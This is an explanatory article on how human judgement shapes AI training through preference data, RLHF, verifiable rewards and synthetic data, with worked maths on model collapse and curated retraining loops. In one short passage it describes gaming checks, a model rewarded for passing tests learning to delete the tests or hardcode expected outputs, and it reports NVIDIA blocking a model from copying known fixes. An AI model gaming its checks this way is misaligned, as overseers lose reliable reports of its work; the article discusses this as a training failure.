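# Synthetic training data and how long human feedback steers AI systems

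## How human judgement enters the training of an AI system

Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model instead of a person. It can be text for another model to imitate, labels that grade text, or whole tasks with their own scoring. Human feedback is an older method, in which people compare a model's answers and developers use those judgements to train it further. Lambert writes in his textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that when developers first trained language models this way, people were the only practical source of good answers and reliable judgements. He writes that this changed with models of the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models now write, grade and filter training material for other models, and also create exercises for them.

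Researchers disagree about whether human judgement still determines what AI systems optimise for. Human judgement enters training at several points and in quite different forms, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The order below is typical, but developers vary the process and often repeat a stage.

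| Stage | What the model learns from | What people supply | What a model can supply instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of running text | Web pages, books, code; the choice of sources | Rewritten documents, worked solutions, exercises |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good answers | Requests, example answers, policies for answering | Answers, simulated users, translations |
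| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | The choice between the two | The choice, often under written principles |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Scores for the model's own attempts | Problems, tests, known answers, grading criteria | New problems, practice environments, grades from a judge model |

Pretraining uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. People supply the raw text, mostly without meaning to, for example by answering questions on forums. Models now supply a good deal of it too. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including written-out reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. For most of this material, the team did not check solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. It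 argues that the model learns from predicting each token, so a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of correct examples, and discarding it would lose more in variety than it gained in accuracy. That seems right for arithmetic slips, which vary randomly, but it is less reassuring about a consistent bias in everything a generating model writes, which would not average out.

Much generated text starts from something a person made. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles. It also describes exercises in moral judgement that took their situations and norms from an existing research dataset, with the reasoning written by a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert describes this as the general pattern, in which human curation starts the progress and synthetic data then scales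 it up.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trained to predict web text learns to respond to requests by imitating example answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, which Lambert describes as primarily synthetic.

NVIDIA's conversational data closely mixes human and model contributions. The developers took opening prompts from collections of real conversations, had one model write several candidate answers to each, and had another model built for judging select the best. To continue the conversation, they had a model play the user, following strategies written by people, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. People therefore contributed the prompts, the strategies and, indirectly, whatever preferences shaped the judge. For safety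 training, a written policy governed how the model-written responses should treat each prompt. NVIDIA then machine-translated these examples into six languages, translated them back, and dropped any whose meaning had changed too much. People spot-checked the best- and worst-scoring translations, so most of the examples went into training without a person reading the translation.

### From choices to a reward

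Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they use preference data, which Lambert calls a "proxy signal" for it. Preference data records which of two or more answers a judge preferred. To collect it, developers have the model produce two answers to the same prompt and ask someone to pick one. They then need a way to turn many such choices into a score for any answer, including answers that no one has compared.

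The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of a judge choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, judges choose each one half the time. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose A 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change these percentages, and a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

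A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard construction. Developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the rule. The penalty for each choice is −log P(winner over loser). This is 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 lower, so training pushes the scores towards people's ranking of the answers.

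Training a reward model on human preferences loses a good deal of information. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and combine many qualities that the method reduces to one number. On complicated matters they can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a circular preference, so the reward model's scores are a compromise that none of the judges expressed.

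Preference labels or scores can also come from an AI model instead of a person, which is called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model reads a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the principles, then picks the answer that fits better. The rest of the training stays the same, because the Bradley-Terry rule does not depend on who chose. AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent. How closely AI labels match human ones is contested.

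Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training would drive the model towards text unlike anything the judges compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or would narrow its output to a few high-scoring answers.

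This objective has an exact solution:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B the other 99%, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With β at 1, A rises to only 2.7%. With β at 0.1, A's probability relative to B's grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and A rises to 99.6%.

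Two consequences matter for human influence. Feedback of this kind reweights what the model could already produce, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so what went into pretraining limits what judges can later bring out. The method can also turn a majority into near-unanimity. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, where judges favour A in 73% of comparisons. With β at 1 the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which mirrors the judges. With β at 0.1 it gives A 99.995% of the time, and the minority's view has practically vanished from its behaviour. (Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures show the direction and rough strength of the pull.)

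Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

and in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the awkward last term cancels. The Bradley-Terry rule then involves nothing but the language model's own probabilities, and developers can fit those to the preference data directly. The technique is simpler, but the human judgement enters through the same records of choices as before.

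### Rewards without a judge for each answer

For some tasks, a program can score a model's attempts automatically, and the resulting training score is called a verifiable reward. Common checks, according to Calvin University's course slides *Training Pipeline*, include comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, running a test suite on code, and confirming that the model called the right tool with the right arguments. No person reviews the individual attempts. Tülu 3's training used this method in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts. It was the main stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, although Lambert notes that a last round combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models.

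People decide what such a check measures, and this can be hard to get right. NVIDIA trained one of its specialist models in software engineering by letting it work in a code repository for up to 200 turns, then giving it a pass-or-fail reward based on tests it could not see. The company reports that this reward sometimes wrongly credited or penalised an attempt. It therefore penalised malformed tool calls and ignored attempts that ran out of time. It also deleted the later history of each repository and blocked downloads so that the model could not copy the correct fix. Each of these changes required people to judge what should count as solving the problem.

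A rubric falls between a plain test and a free choice. It is a list of criteria for a single task, which a judge model applies one by one. For a request to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibit, one criterion might be that the answer names exactly five, and another that its language stimulates curiosity. Experts write some rubrics themselves. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from training on modest amounts of expert-written rubric data. On the 75-prompt benchmark released with it, the best model met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses human knowledge of the field, with help from a language model, to define how a web application should behave. Those criteria then guide both the writing of the training tasks and the scoring of the results. A mistake in the criteria would therefore affect both, so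 comparing the tasks with the scoring would not reveal it.

Training recipes from 2026 often end with a stage in which models teach other models. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, then had the main model write its own answers. The relevant specialist scored each token by how much more or less probable it was under the specialist than under the main model. These scores give far more detailed guidance than a single pass or fail. People do not take part directly in the scoring, so their preferences can affect it only through the specialists.

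### What generated data is for

The risks of synthetic data depend on how it is used. A model trained to imitate synthetic text picks up the good and bad habits of the model that wrote it, but a single faulty passage among billions does limited harm. Synthetic labels that judge answers affect the new system indirectly, by training a reward model. An error that recurs across the labels shifts the reward model, which then scores every answer the new system tries, including kinds of answer that nobody labelled.

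The tasks an AI system practises on determine what it gets good at. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model generates practice environments for AI agents, and a pipeline repairs and verifies them until 100 have passed. An agent then trains on those environments with rewards from tests alone, without a learned reward model. People designed the pipeline and its acceptance standard but did not write the environments. Synthetic text can thus make up most of a training corpus while people still decide what gets rewarded, and a corpus written entirely by people can be paired with a reward that comes entirely from machines.

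### When feedback steers

Feedback steers a model if different feedback would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. For example, if judges had preferred short answers to long ones, the model should have given shorter answers. A random difference in its behaviour would not show that anyone had steered it. This test is needed because counting tokens does not settle who is in control.

The test can be applied directly to the exact solution above. If every choice in the preference data is reversed, the fitted rewards change sign, so an answer that had gained on its rival by a factor of 22,000 now loses by the same factor. If β is very large, the same reversal hardly changes the model. The strength of steering therefore depends on the reward gaps and on β, neither of which is a proportion of the training data. Outside the formula, the test is harder to run because it requires training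 the model again with different feedback, which takes little compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one.

The human share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how much human judgement shapes the model. A constitution of a few pages is a tiny fraction of a model's training data, yet it can affect every label the judge model produces. Rewriting a principle changes those labels to the extent that the judge follows it. Human judgement can also be plentiful and have no effect. According to the Calvin University slides, a pass-or-fail test gives the same reward to a five-line solution and a 500-line solution if both pass. Even if every engineer in the company prefers the short one, the model will not learn that preference from this reward.

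People can steer an AI system and still judge badly. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to delete the tests or write the expected outputs straight into the code. The people who set that reward had a strong influence, since a different check would have produced different behaviour, but they taught the model something they did not want. This kind of human error is a separate problem from a lack of human influence, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

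There are three competing views of how human judgement now shapes training. The first is that generated data erases the human signal, because models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and then accuracy, an effect known as model collapse. The second is that human selection preserves the signal, because people's preferences keep accumulating as long as they choose which outputs enter the next round of training, no matter who or what wrote the text. The third is that people still steer training, but now through written rules and automatic tests instead of labels. How long human feedback can keep steering AI systems depends on questions that these views answer differently. They differ on whether AI labels can replace human ones, whether people who increasingly work with AI systems still judge independently of them, and whether those people can competently judge work that is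 harder than their own. They also differ on whether values that people instil at one stage survive later training and pass on to successor models.

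## The view that generated data erases what people put in

The argument that generated data erases human influence rests on model collapse. Each model learns from a sample of the previous model's output, so it cannot learn what that sample leaves out. This can happen even when people judge well. If developers let it continue long enough, people could still write careful principles and label answers conscientiously, but they would be correcting a model that had lost much of what people think and say.

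*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes an early stage of collapse from a late one. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output varies very little and hardly resembles the original data. Early collapse is easy to miss because a test of mostly common cases will show little change.

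### How the errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error, the main one being sampling. A finite sample can leave out rare things by chance. If one document in 1,000 expresses some view, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it 37% of the time. A model that took its probabilities only from a sample that missed the view would give it a probability of zero, and the model's output could never bring the view back.

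A model's limited capacity also causes errors. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts much of its probability between them, where there is little data, and a larger sample would not help. Finally, the training procedure has biases that would remain even with unlimited data and a large enough model. These errors can cancel or reinforce one another. A more flexible model can fit both peaks, but it can also fit the chance features of its sample more closely.

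Sampling error alone can erase what people put in. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample, then generates the next sample from them. The frequencies drift up and down at random, and any item that reaches zero stays there. Eventually only one item is left, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original frequency. A view found in 30% of the original documents therefore has a 70% chance of eventually disappearing, even though it was not rare to begin with. People's input still has some influence because the original documents set the odds, but chance determines which item survives.

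The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how fast this goes. Draw 100 values from a normal distribution and refit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Because that mean comes from the same sample, it lies closer to the values than the true mean does, and the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. Repeating this for t generations with n samples each gives

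expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, and after 100 generations about 37% of it is left.

Correcting this bias does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one under the corrected estimate, even though its expected value doesn't shrink. This happens because the errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so a typical run loses variance even while a few high-variance runs keep the average from falling. With 100 samples per generation, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of its starting value with the correction and about 13% without it. The fitted mean also drifts away from the original.

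Extreme values are lost disproportionately. If the variance drops to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean fall from 32% of the data to 10%. Values more than three original standard deviations away fall from one in 370 draws to about one in 1.4 million.

Larger samples slow the collapse. With 10,000 samples per generation, 99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so sampling error alone would take an extremely long time to collapse the whole distribution. Rare content doesn't have this protection, because its survival depends on how many times it appears in the sample. A view expected to appear once in a sample will be missing 37% of the time, however large the sample is.

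### Collapse in small language models and image generators

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it read each 64-token block of that collection and write the next 64 tokens, which gave them an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They ran each experiment five times and measured perplexity on the original test text. (A perplexity of 34 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.)

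Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well, a loss reported as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. In one example of degraded text, a ninth-generation model given a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases caused the degradation, and perplexity doubled.

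This experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works in language models, but it may exaggerate the speed. The model was small even for its time. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so each dataset was narrower than the model's own distribution even before any sampling error. Keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage over the generations they ran, although they call the process inevitable.

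Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", and autophagy means self-eating. A later paper from the same group, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), notes that fresh real data prevented the decline.

### When more data stops helping

A model can keep improving on generated data and still improve less than it should. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows, usually as a power of the amount of data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out how these laws change when the data come from another model. They assume that the things a model has to learn, such as words or skills, follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. A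 generating model that has seen T₀ examples covers only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items. A second model, which trains on T examples of the first one's output, then has an error of roughly

T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

If β is 1.5, c is 1/3. A first model trained on a million examples covers about the 10,000 most common items, and the second term stays at 0.01 however much text that model generates. Raising T from a million to a billion cuts the second model's error only from 0.02 to 0.011, while with real data the error would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. Each further generation of the same size adds another 0.01.

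Dohmatob and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama2-7B on generated Wikipedia-style text. They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A second model trained on its answers failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on the original data had learned. Sampling was only part of the cause. Developers often set a model to skip unlikely tokens or favour likely ones, and both settings directly shrink the tails of the distribution. The image experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues also included this kind of bias.

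A little real data helps a good deal in this setting. If 1% of the mix above is real, the error stops improving until about 100 million examples, then starts falling again. The recovery is weaker when the right answer is a matter of probability, as it usually is in ordinary text.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a harsher conclusion. They study linear regression, in which a model learns a weighted sum that predicts one quantity from others, and they let the synthetic examples follow different weights from the real ones. If a share p of the data is synthetic, then with plentiful data an extra error remains of about

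p² × the mismatch between synthetic and real weights

Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce the extra error from synthetic data, which is why "Strong Model Collapse" says that as little as 1% synthetic data may be enough for collapse. But this error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. It still limits how much a model can improve, but the limit matters only once the model is already very accurate. The paper also finds that larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data differs substantially from the real data, although beyond a certain size the effect can reverse.

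*A Tale of Tails* and *Strong Model Collapse* study different faults in generated data, which is why they seem to disagree about whether a little real data is enough. In *A Tale of Tails*, the generated examples are correct but don't cover every case, so real examples can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generated examples are systematically wrong, and real examples can only dilute them. Systematic error looks more dangerous for steering, because if a model misrepresents what people want, its data will push the next model towards the same mistake for as long as they stay in the training mix.

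### Why lost tails matter for steering

People can only reward behaviour that a model shows. Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups. Rare views and minority preferences are therefore among the first things lost when models train on generated data.

This affects what judges see in preference training. If a kind of answer has a probability of one in 370, judges who make 10,000 comparisons will see it about 54 times among their 20,000 answers. If the probability is one in 1.4 million, they will almost certainly never see it. Judges could in principle bring it back, since with β (here the penalty on movement in preference training) at 0.1, an extra reward of about 0.8 would undo the whole loss. But the preference data would contain nothing about it, so the reward model's score for it would be a guess.

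Preference training can also speed up the loss. When judges favour answer A over answer B in 73% of comparisons, strong optimisation can leave the model with about a one in 22,000 chance of giving B. If the next model learns from 1,000 of that model's answers to the question, there is about a 96% chance that none of them will be B. One round of preference training and one round of imitation can therefore remove a view that more than a quarter of the judgements supported, without a hundred generations of drift. The erasure view is most convincing here, because fine-tuning new models on the answers of finished ones is an ordinary way to use synthetic data.

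### Keeping the old data

Most of the loops above discard each generation's data when the next arrives. Developers have no reason to do this, and many old web pages stay up while new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) makes this objection and shows for linear regression that if each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since, the error stays below a fixed bound however many generations follow.

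A simpler case, estimating an average, shows why. Suppose each generation draws n values around the previous estimate, with a constant variance σ². If new data replace old, every generation adds σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/i as much and adds σ²/n × 1/i². The total is then

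σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations of 100 values each, replacing the data leaves an error variance equal to σ² itself, while accumulating them leaves 0.016σ². The original values alone would have given 0.01σ². The same constant appears in the title of a 2024 paper by Dey and Donoho, *Universality of the π²/6 pathway in avoiding model collapse*, which *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites.

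By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, but this is enough to keep the estimate stable. Accumulation limits the damage, but *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* describes models in such loops as levelling off at a quality no better than the first generation's. It adds that researchers had not yet found a way to prevent decline completely in a loop without outside information.

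How far the result extends beyond regression depends on technical conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation with accumulating data avoids collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, the paper constructs cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast, although the same method would converge to the truth if all the data were real. These cases are artificial, and the paper leaves open exactly which conditions determine whether collapse occurs.

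Drawing larger samples in each generation is an alternative to keeping old ones, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each estimate has some random error and a small bias, both of which shrink as samples grow. The estimates stay near the truth if sample sizes grow faster than the square of the generation number, and drift away if they grow more slowly. The hundredth generation would therefore need more than 10,000 times as much data as the first.

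### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; final version in *Physical Review Letters*, 14 May 2026) found that a single real data point can prevent collapse, even among an unlimited number of generated ones. The paper is a theoretical study of exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls in an hour.

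When such a model trains by maximum likelihood on nothing but its own output, its averages drift without any preferred direction until they reach a value they cannot leave. Jangjoo and colleagues then add m data points from an outside source at every round of retraining. With a million generated points, one outside point has only a tiny effect on each round, but the random drift per round is just as tiny, and the outside point keeps pulling towards its source. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to

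e^(−2m × KL(q, θ))

where q is the outside source and KL measures how far the model is from it. The model therefore keeps moving around the truth and doesn't get stuck.

The estimated mean can still move a long way. Suppose the true distribution is a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and one real point enters at each round. By the formula, the estimated mean then averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate of 1 or 3 is not unusual. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 100 real points per round, and generating more data doesn't reduce that number. The real data also have to arrive at every round, so one human example at the start would not be enough.

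The paper acknowledges a larger limitation, which is that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime. Roudi names larger and more complex models as the next step in Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*.

Part of the trouble is that "collapse" covers several different claims, as Schaeffer and colleagues have argued, and the papers above use it in different senses. In *Lost in Retraining* it means that variety shrinks to almost nothing, while in *Strong Model Collapse* it means that error stops falling as data grow, which can happen to a model that works well. One real data point can prevent the first kind of collapse without affecting the second, and neither result guarantees that a particular rare view survives.

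### Tests on larger language models

The question matters mainly for large language models, where the evidence is milder. Live Science reports that no deployed system has collapsed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is a large controlled comparison of ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. It covers more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. For the first kind of synthetic text, a model rewrote existing web pages, either in clearer prose or as questions and answers. For the second, a model wrote new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from web pages.

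Rewritten text did no visible harm. On its own it was no better than web text, but a mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy as web text alone five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. Textbook-style text on its own did notably worse than web text. A mix with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two thirds stayed behind. Kang and colleagues call this mixed evidence on model collapse, since only the textbook results fit the predictions.

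The difference makes sense if missing content is the main problem. A rewritten page still contains what its human author wanted to say, whereas a textbook chapter written from a few keywords contains what the generating model was most likely to produce. If that is right, whether a person supplied the content matters more than who wrote the words. But the study cannot rule out early collapse, because it covers only one generation and measures prediction error averaged over a range of texts, and rare views barely affect that average.

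A better instrument would measure variety directly. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that needs only a model's output. It converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines the vectors into a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how far the sentences spread out in each direction. The score is the sum of the natural logarithms of these eigenvalues. If the spread in one direction falls to a hundredth of its former value, the score drops by 4.6, even if that direction contributed almost nothing to the total spread. The score is therefore sensitive to small losses that an average would hide. However, a developer still can't tell from it whether the lost variety consisted of spelling mistakes or minority opinions.

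### How much of the web AI systems write

The practical risk depends on how much generated text ends up in training data unintentionally. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of 10,000 pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share in 2026 was about 9% on .com domains, just under 5% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it was 35%.

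These figures are approximate. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset, so the 35% describes dated pages, not all new ones. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of those were presumably false alarms. A page counts even if a person wrote it and an AI system substantially edited it, and sites behind paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented.

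Nine pages in ten still show no significant sign of AI, which fits the case where generated text accumulates alongside human text much better than the case where it replaces human text. Under the formula in *Strong Model Collapse*, data that is 10% synthetic causes 1% of the extra error that fully synthetic data would, and data that is 35% synthetic causes about 12%. The outlook is worse for anything recent, because new social questions and changes in opinion on old ones can only appear in new pages, which an archive of older text cannot replace. Developers can leave out the generated pages they can detect, but heavily edited human writing is hard to classify.

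### Diversity without influence

In nearly all of these results, models train on their predecessors' unfiltered output, including nonsense such as the jackrabbit text. Developers normally discard such output, and choosing what to keep can change how models turn out after repeated rounds of training.

The results also measure how faithfully a model reproduces a distribution, not whether people influence its goals. *Lost in Retraining* describes a case where the two differ. Developers often add a penalty during training that pulls a model's parameters towards values chosen in advance. In some of the paper's models, such a penalty prevents collapse and preserves variety without any outside data. But the long-run behaviour then depends only on the penalty, not on the human data that started the loop.

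Measured variety can also fall because training has given people what they asked for. If judges consistently prefer short answers, for example, preference training makes long ones rare. Even a perfect copy of human writing would not determine a system's goals. It would contain careful doctors' advice and fraudsters' sales talk in their original proportions, and whether the finished system resembles the doctors or the fraudsters would depend on what developers reward afterwards.

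## The view that human selection keeps steering models trained on their own output

People rarely publish everything a model gives them. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like best. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, includes only the enlarged images. A model trained on it therefore learns from both Midjourney's output and users' many small choices about which images to keep.

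Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that users' choices about which outputs to keep can have the effect of preference training, without anyone recording the rejected samples or fitting a reward model. If each new model trains on the outputs users liked and kept, the models move towards what users like as a by-product. The researchers conclude that a growing share of curated synthetic data on the web would automatically optimise future models for people's preferences. Generated data would then carry human influence from one model to the next instead of erasing it.

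### How users' picks change the next model

In each generation the current model produces K samples, and a user picks one. The chance of picking sample x_k is

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K)))

where r measures how much users like a sample. With two samples this is the Bradley-Terry rule. Developers never need to know r, because the next model trains only on the picks.

The theory assumes that the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. A sample's new probability is then its old one times a factor that depends on how often it wins. The factor is always below K, since even a sample that won every time would only become K times as common. When K is large, the rule becomes simple:

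new probability of x = old probability of x × e^(r(x)) / average of e^r

After t generations, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(t × r). This distribution is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 1/t, so ten generations of selection have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 0.1. A developer chooses β in preference training, but here it falls with every generation, so the original model's influence weakens without anyone deciding that it should.

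Selection needs differences to work on. If users liked every sample equally, they would pick at random and the next model would be the same as the last. With large K, the size of the improvement is

next average of e^r = current average + variance of e^r / current average

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K, the average rises by at least (K − 1)/K × variance / e^(r*), where r* is the highest reward the original model can reach.

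The same inequality shows why the variance disappears. The average of e^r can never exceed e^(r*), so the improvements must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations. Each improvement is at least a fixed fraction of the current generation's variance, so the variance must shrink towards zero. In the end the models produce only outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the top keep their original proportions, because users choose among them at random. Selection therefore removes variety in the qualities users care about, but preserves variety in other qualities if they are unrelated to those.

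### Ten rounds on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, a selection step kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. An image classifier with about 92% accuracy stood in for the users.

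When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. The theory predicts this, and it counts as success in the narrow sense that the reward, which stood in for users' preferences, favoured aeroplanes.

In their next, more worrying experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever class it was confident about. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal. The measured precision of the images rose, so checking the quality of individual images would not have revealed the problem. People who pick attractive pictures could likewise change what the pictures show without meaning to. The raters for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of rated AI images, were not diverse and came mostly from rich Western countries,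 according to its documentation.

Adding real images at every round prevented most of this. With the confidence reward and a mix of two thirds real images and one third selected ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

The theory gives two guarantees for such mixtures, in which the reference data can be human-made or come from the original model. The average of e^r stays above its level in the reference data, so selection still has an effect. The models also stay within a fixed distance of the reference data, as long as the selected samples make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of samples users choose from each time. For example, if users choose from four images and their picks make up a sixth of the training data, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as it was in the reference data. The mix in the CIFAR-10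 run meets the 1/K limit only if each choice is between two images, so the stability Ferbach and colleagues observed may go further than they proved.

### When people change their minds

An example with two answers shows how vanishing variance affects steering. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, users' reward for A is 1 higher than for B, and K is large. Each generation multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7. A makes up 73% of the output after one generation, and its odds are about 22,000 to 1 after ten.

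Suppose people later realise that B was the better answer. If the tenth model produces 10,000 samples, there is about a 64% chance that none of them is B. Users would then have no B to select, and it could be lost for good. If B does survive, it takes another ten generations of the reversed preference to get back to even. With four samples to choose from, as in Midjourney, B declines more slowly, but becomes equally rare after only about two more generations.

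As the variance shrinks, selection raises the average of e^r by less, from 0.40 in the first generation to 0.00005 in the eleventh. To a developer who watched only the reward, the model would appear to have learned what people wanted and stabilized. But selection for a new preference between A and B would also have little effect, because the variance would be just as small.

Reference data changes this because it sets a floor. If half of every generation's training data comes from the original even mix, B can never fall below 25%. The next share of A is then

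0.25 + 0.5 × (e × a) / (e × a + 1 − a)

where a is its current share, and this settles at about 67%. When users reverse their preference, B has a majority after one generation and reaches 67% after about four.

This safety has a price, because users can no longer push A beyond 75% however much they prefer it. A much smaller share of reference data gives a better bargain in this example:

| Reference share of training data | Where A settles | Copies of B expected in 10,000 samples | Generations before a reversed preference gives B a majority |
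|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% | 0.45 after ten generations, then fewer | More than ten, if B survives |
| 1% | 99.2% | 79 | 5 |
| 50% | 67% | About 3,250 | 1 |

With 1% reference data, users get almost exactly what they want and can still change their minds. But this depends on B being common in the reference data. If only one reference answer in 1,000 were B, the 1% would guarantee B a probability of only one in 100,000.

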